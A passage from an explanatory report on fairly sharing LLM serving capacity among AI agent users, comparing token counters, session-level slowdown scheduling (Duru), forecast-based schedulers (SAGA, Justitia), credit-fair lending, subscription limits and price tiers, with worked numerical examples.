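| Limit of 30 requests per minute | 309 | 747 |

Even perfect forecasts reduced the counter's gap by only about 10 percent, so an operator can share a server fairly without forecasts. The strictest request limit produced the smallest gap by turning away work, but the server processed less than half as many tokens.

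The token counter limits how much users' total service can differ, but a user can still wait a long time for any one response. In *Token Latency Fairness*, Bali, Ponnapalli and colleagues (2026) tested a server shared by a light user and a heavy one. The light user waited about 90 seconds for the first token under the token counter, compared with 3.2 seconds under the researchers' own system. Sheng and colleagues, by contrast, had found that a light user's response time hardly changed as another user's demand grew.

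Both results are possible because the counter's guarantee is loose. At the average speed in the Chatbot Arena replay, that guarantee would allow a light user's request to wait about half a minute behind a single heavy user, and longer with more users. Bali and colleagues instead guarantee that each token arrives at most a set time later than it would if the user had a fixed share of the server to themselves. Their system must estimate how fast the server would run in that case but doesn't need a forecast from the agent.

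Token counts also miss some of what an agent uses. An agent running a sleep command adds almost nothing to its user's token count while it occupies a container that others could use. An agent waiting for a tool can also take up memory on the model server, leaving less room for other users, if the server keeps the session's processed text. *SAGA* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) reports that this text takes up about 10.7 gigabytes for a 32,000-token session on a 70-billion-parameter model. An operator whose users share both tokens and machines should therefore meter the use of both.

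### Fairness across a whole agent run

An agent that makes forty calls can finish very late even if each call is treated reasonably, because small delays add up. *Towards Fair Resource Sharing in Agentic LLM Serving* (Lee, Hu and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures fairness over the whole session. Its system, Duru, compares the service a session was entitled to under equal sharing with the work the server has done for that session so far.

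Suppose a session needs 10 minutes of model time when it runs alone, but it shares one server with three others throughout and is entitled to a quarter of the capacity. It should take 40 minutes, not counting tool waits. If it takes 80, its normalized slowdown is 2, meaning it got half the service it was entitled to. Duru calculates this slowdown continuously and gives priority to the sessions that are furthest behind.

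Duru estimates how long the completed work would have taken on an idle server, using speeds measured in advance for different context lengths. It doesn't forecast how much work remains. In tests on recorded coding sessions, its estimates were off by less than 2 percent on average. They also account for differences in the time each token takes, which a token count leaves out. When Lee and colleagues increased the context from 3,840 to 122,880 tokens, each token took 2.7 to 3.8 times as long to generate on two of their three models.

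Their measurements show that a server can become more efficient and less fair at the same time. Keeping processed text in memory between an agent's calls lowered the median normalized slowdown from 1.4 to 1.0, but raised the 99th percentile from 6.6 to 10.7. Some agents stayed in memory while others waited to get in. With only 100 agents in the test, the 99th percentile depends on one or two of them.

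Across 15 combinations of model, workload and hardware, Duru reduced the 99th percentile by 44 percent on average compared with a scheduler from NVIDIA's serving software, while processing between 92 and 127 percent as much work. In one of the 15, fairness got worse because long inputs from some agents slowed the others even after they had been admitted. Duru divides capacity between sessions, not users. Extra sub-agents within a session don't increase its share, but a user who starts ten sessions gets ten shares.

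Other systems base fairness on forecasts. Guo and colleagues base SAGA's fairness rule on each task's expected completion time, and they acknowledge that these estimates may be inaccurate for kinds of agents the system hasn't profiled. Users with new kinds of work could therefore be treated less reliably than those with routine work. SAGA finished tasks 1.64 times as fast as a common server with caching, but its peak throughput was about 30 percent below that of a scheduler designed for batch work. The fairness rule may not explain all of the lower throughput, because SAGA also changes how the server stores and places sessions.

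*Justitia* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses forecasts to shorten waits without finishing any job much later than equal sharing would. Suppose a 10-minute job and a 30-minute job arrive together. With equal shares, they finish after 20 and 40 minutes. If the short job gets the whole machine first, it finishes after 10 minutes and the long job still finishes after 40. Justitia generally runs jobs in the order they would finish under equal sharing.

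It finds that order with a virtual clock that advances by the amount of service each active job would have received under equal sharing. A job's tag is the clock reading when it arrives plus the amount of service it is forecast to need, and the job with the lowest tag goes first. A 60-minute job that arrives when the clock reads zero has a tag of 60. New 5-minute jobs can go ahead of it only until the clock reaches 55, whereas under shortest-job-first they could go ahead of it forever.

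In tests with 300 agents, the average completion time was 57.5 percent lower under Justitia than under the token counter, and 92 percent of agents finished no later. When Yang and colleagues multiplied or divided the resource-use figures by random factors of up to 3, the average completion time rose by only 9.5 percent.

That is less reassuring for the Sol user, because the random errors affected all agents alike, while Sol's forecasts are consistently higher than Fable's. If all twenty jobs in the opening example arrive together and count as separate agents, Justitia would also run the Fable user's ten first. If jobs keep arriving, its virtual clock limits how much Sol jobs are delayed. A Sol job's tag is 30 minutes above the clock at its arrival and a Fable job's is 13, so a later Fable job can go ahead of a Sol job only if it arrives within 17 minutes of it on that clock.

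The forecasts in these tests also came from small models trained on 100 past runs of each type of agent, not from the agents themselves. The forecasts were still off by 53 percent on average. The agents followed fixed patterns, such as summarizing parts of a document in parallel and merging the results, and this is probably easier to forecast than open-ended work.

### Repaying users who gave up capacity earlier

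Max-min fairness has no memory if the operator applies it separately in each period. Zahedi and Freeman (2026), in *Credit Fairness*, illustrate this with three users who each contribute one machine to a pool. Two of them want two machines in every period. The third wants none in the first two periods and six in the third:

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 4 |
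| User 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 4 |
| User 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Each of the three users wanted six machine-periods in total, but the user who lent a machine twice got only one. Under a credit-fair rule that wastes nothing, that user would have two credits by the last period, and the other two would owe one each. The user with credits would then get all three machines, and everyone would end with three machine-periods.

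Favouring whoever has received the least so far can leave users worse off than if they had kept their machines to themselves. Zahedi and Freeman proved that a credit-fair rule that never wastes useful capacity avoids this problem, but can't be truthful if it treats all users alike. Under their mechanism, LendRecoup, a user never gains from a false report in the current period but may gain later.

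An agent's overestimate can use up its user's credits. If every machine in the pool has been requested and the agent asks for three but needs one, its user spends credits on two idle machines. Like a charge for unused reserved time, this gives users a reason to check the forecast but penalizes those whose work is hard to predict. Basing credits on metered use would avoid the penalty, but the proofs assume that credits follow reported demand.

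The token counter is designed to cancel any credit users build up during quiet periods. When Sheng and colleagues left out this step, a user who had been mostly idle later received far more service than the other user. Which approach is fairer depends on who owns the capacity. Departments that each paid for a third of a cluster have a good claim to get back the capacity they lent while idle. Customers of a commercial service haven't lent anything by staying away, and a large saved balance would let one of them crowd out everyone else for hours. Departments could also crowd each other out this way, so a limit on how much credit each can save seems sensible.

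Users have to agree on what "fair" means before choosing any of these rules. Respondents to the small British survey by Zachariadis and colleagues did not all define it the same way.

### Subscription limits, price tiers and overruns

Commercial services mostly ration capacity with usage limits and prices. IT Brew interviewed CJ Combs, a consultant who had reached his limit on Anthropic's Claude Design and had to wait another 13 hours and 54 minutes. Subscribers like him face session limits and weekly caps. They can wait, pay for extra usage, or move the work to another company's tool, which Combs said can feel like starting from scratch.

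A token forecast that is too low is a particular problem near such a limit. Suppose a subscriber has 500,000 tokens left and the agent forecasts 300,000 for a job that needs a million. The limit protects other users from the extra demand, but the subscriber may end up with half-finished work. A fixed limit also applies when the servers are quiet, so it can leave capacity idle, as the request limits did in the Chatbot Arena replay.

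Customers who pay by use can often choose how long to wait. Lee and colleagues list six tiers among cloud providers:

| Tier | What the customer gets |
|---|---|
| Dedicated | Machines that no other customer uses |
| Reserved | Guaranteed throughput |
| Priority | Faster service on shared machines |
| Standard | Shared capacity that slows down under load |
| Flex | A discount for slower or restricted service |
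| Batch | A discount for work that can finish later |

Microsoft's Azure, Google and Amazon all sell a priority tier. Anthropic offers a similar choice by charging double for faster output and half price for batch jobs. These tiers let customers show how urgent their work is without forecasting its length. They suit a company that charges its customers, but within a university they would favour the groups with the most money. Operators can also use a token counter to create tiers by giving users different weights, so that a user with a weight of two gets twice the service of a user with a weight of one when both are waiting.

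If a run uses twice what the agent forecast, who bears the cost depends on the arrangement:

| Arrangement | Who bears the overrun |
|---|---|
| Billing per token | The user, who pays for the extra tokens |
| Subscription with a limit | The user, who reaches the limit sooner |
| Fixed quote | The vendor, who has to absorb the cost |
| Shared machine, shortest forecast first | Everyone whose job is waiting behind the run |
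| Shared machine, metered shares | Mainly the user, whose next jobs wait longer |

### Shorter average waits or protected shares

Running short jobs first lowers the average wait, but it can leave one user with no machine time. Suppose Ann has a single 60-minute job, and Ben submits a 5-minute job every five minutes. Under shortest-job-first, Ben's jobs take up the whole machine and Ann's never runs. If the scheduler meters usage and gives each user half the machine, Ann's job finishes after two hours. By then Ben has an hour of unfinished work, and until he submits jobs less often, each new one waits about an hour.

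Metered shares also protect users whose agents forecast badly. If Ann's job took five minutes but her agent had forecast 60, shortest-job-first would make it wait as long as a 60-minute job. Under metered shares, the wrong forecast wouldn't matter.

An operator can keep some of the benefits of both by dividing capacity between users according to metered use, then running each user's jobs in order of forecast length. A wrong or dishonest forecast then mostly affects the order of that user's own jobs. In the opening example, the Sol user's bias would no longer matter, because raising all of that user's forecasts by the same factor doesn't change the order of their jobs.

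How much fair sharing adds to the average completion time depends on how different the users' jobs are. Suppose two users each have jobs of 1, 2 and 10 minutes. Running all six from shortest to longest gives an average completion time of 9.2 minutes. Always choosing the user with the least use so far, and running their shortest job, gives the same average. If one user instead has three 10-minute jobs and the other has three 1-minute jobs, choosing by least use raises the average from 12.5 minutes to 15.5. The user with the short jobs gets them 6.7 minutes later on average, while the other user's jobs finish less than a minute sooner.

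In that last case, the protection isn't worth the delay, because the short jobs would soon have finished anyway. It is more useful when short jobs keep arriving, as Ben's do. An operator whose queue empties several times a day can therefore run the job with the shortest corrected forecast first and give priority to any job that has waited too long. If the machine is nearly always full, metered shares are the safer choice.
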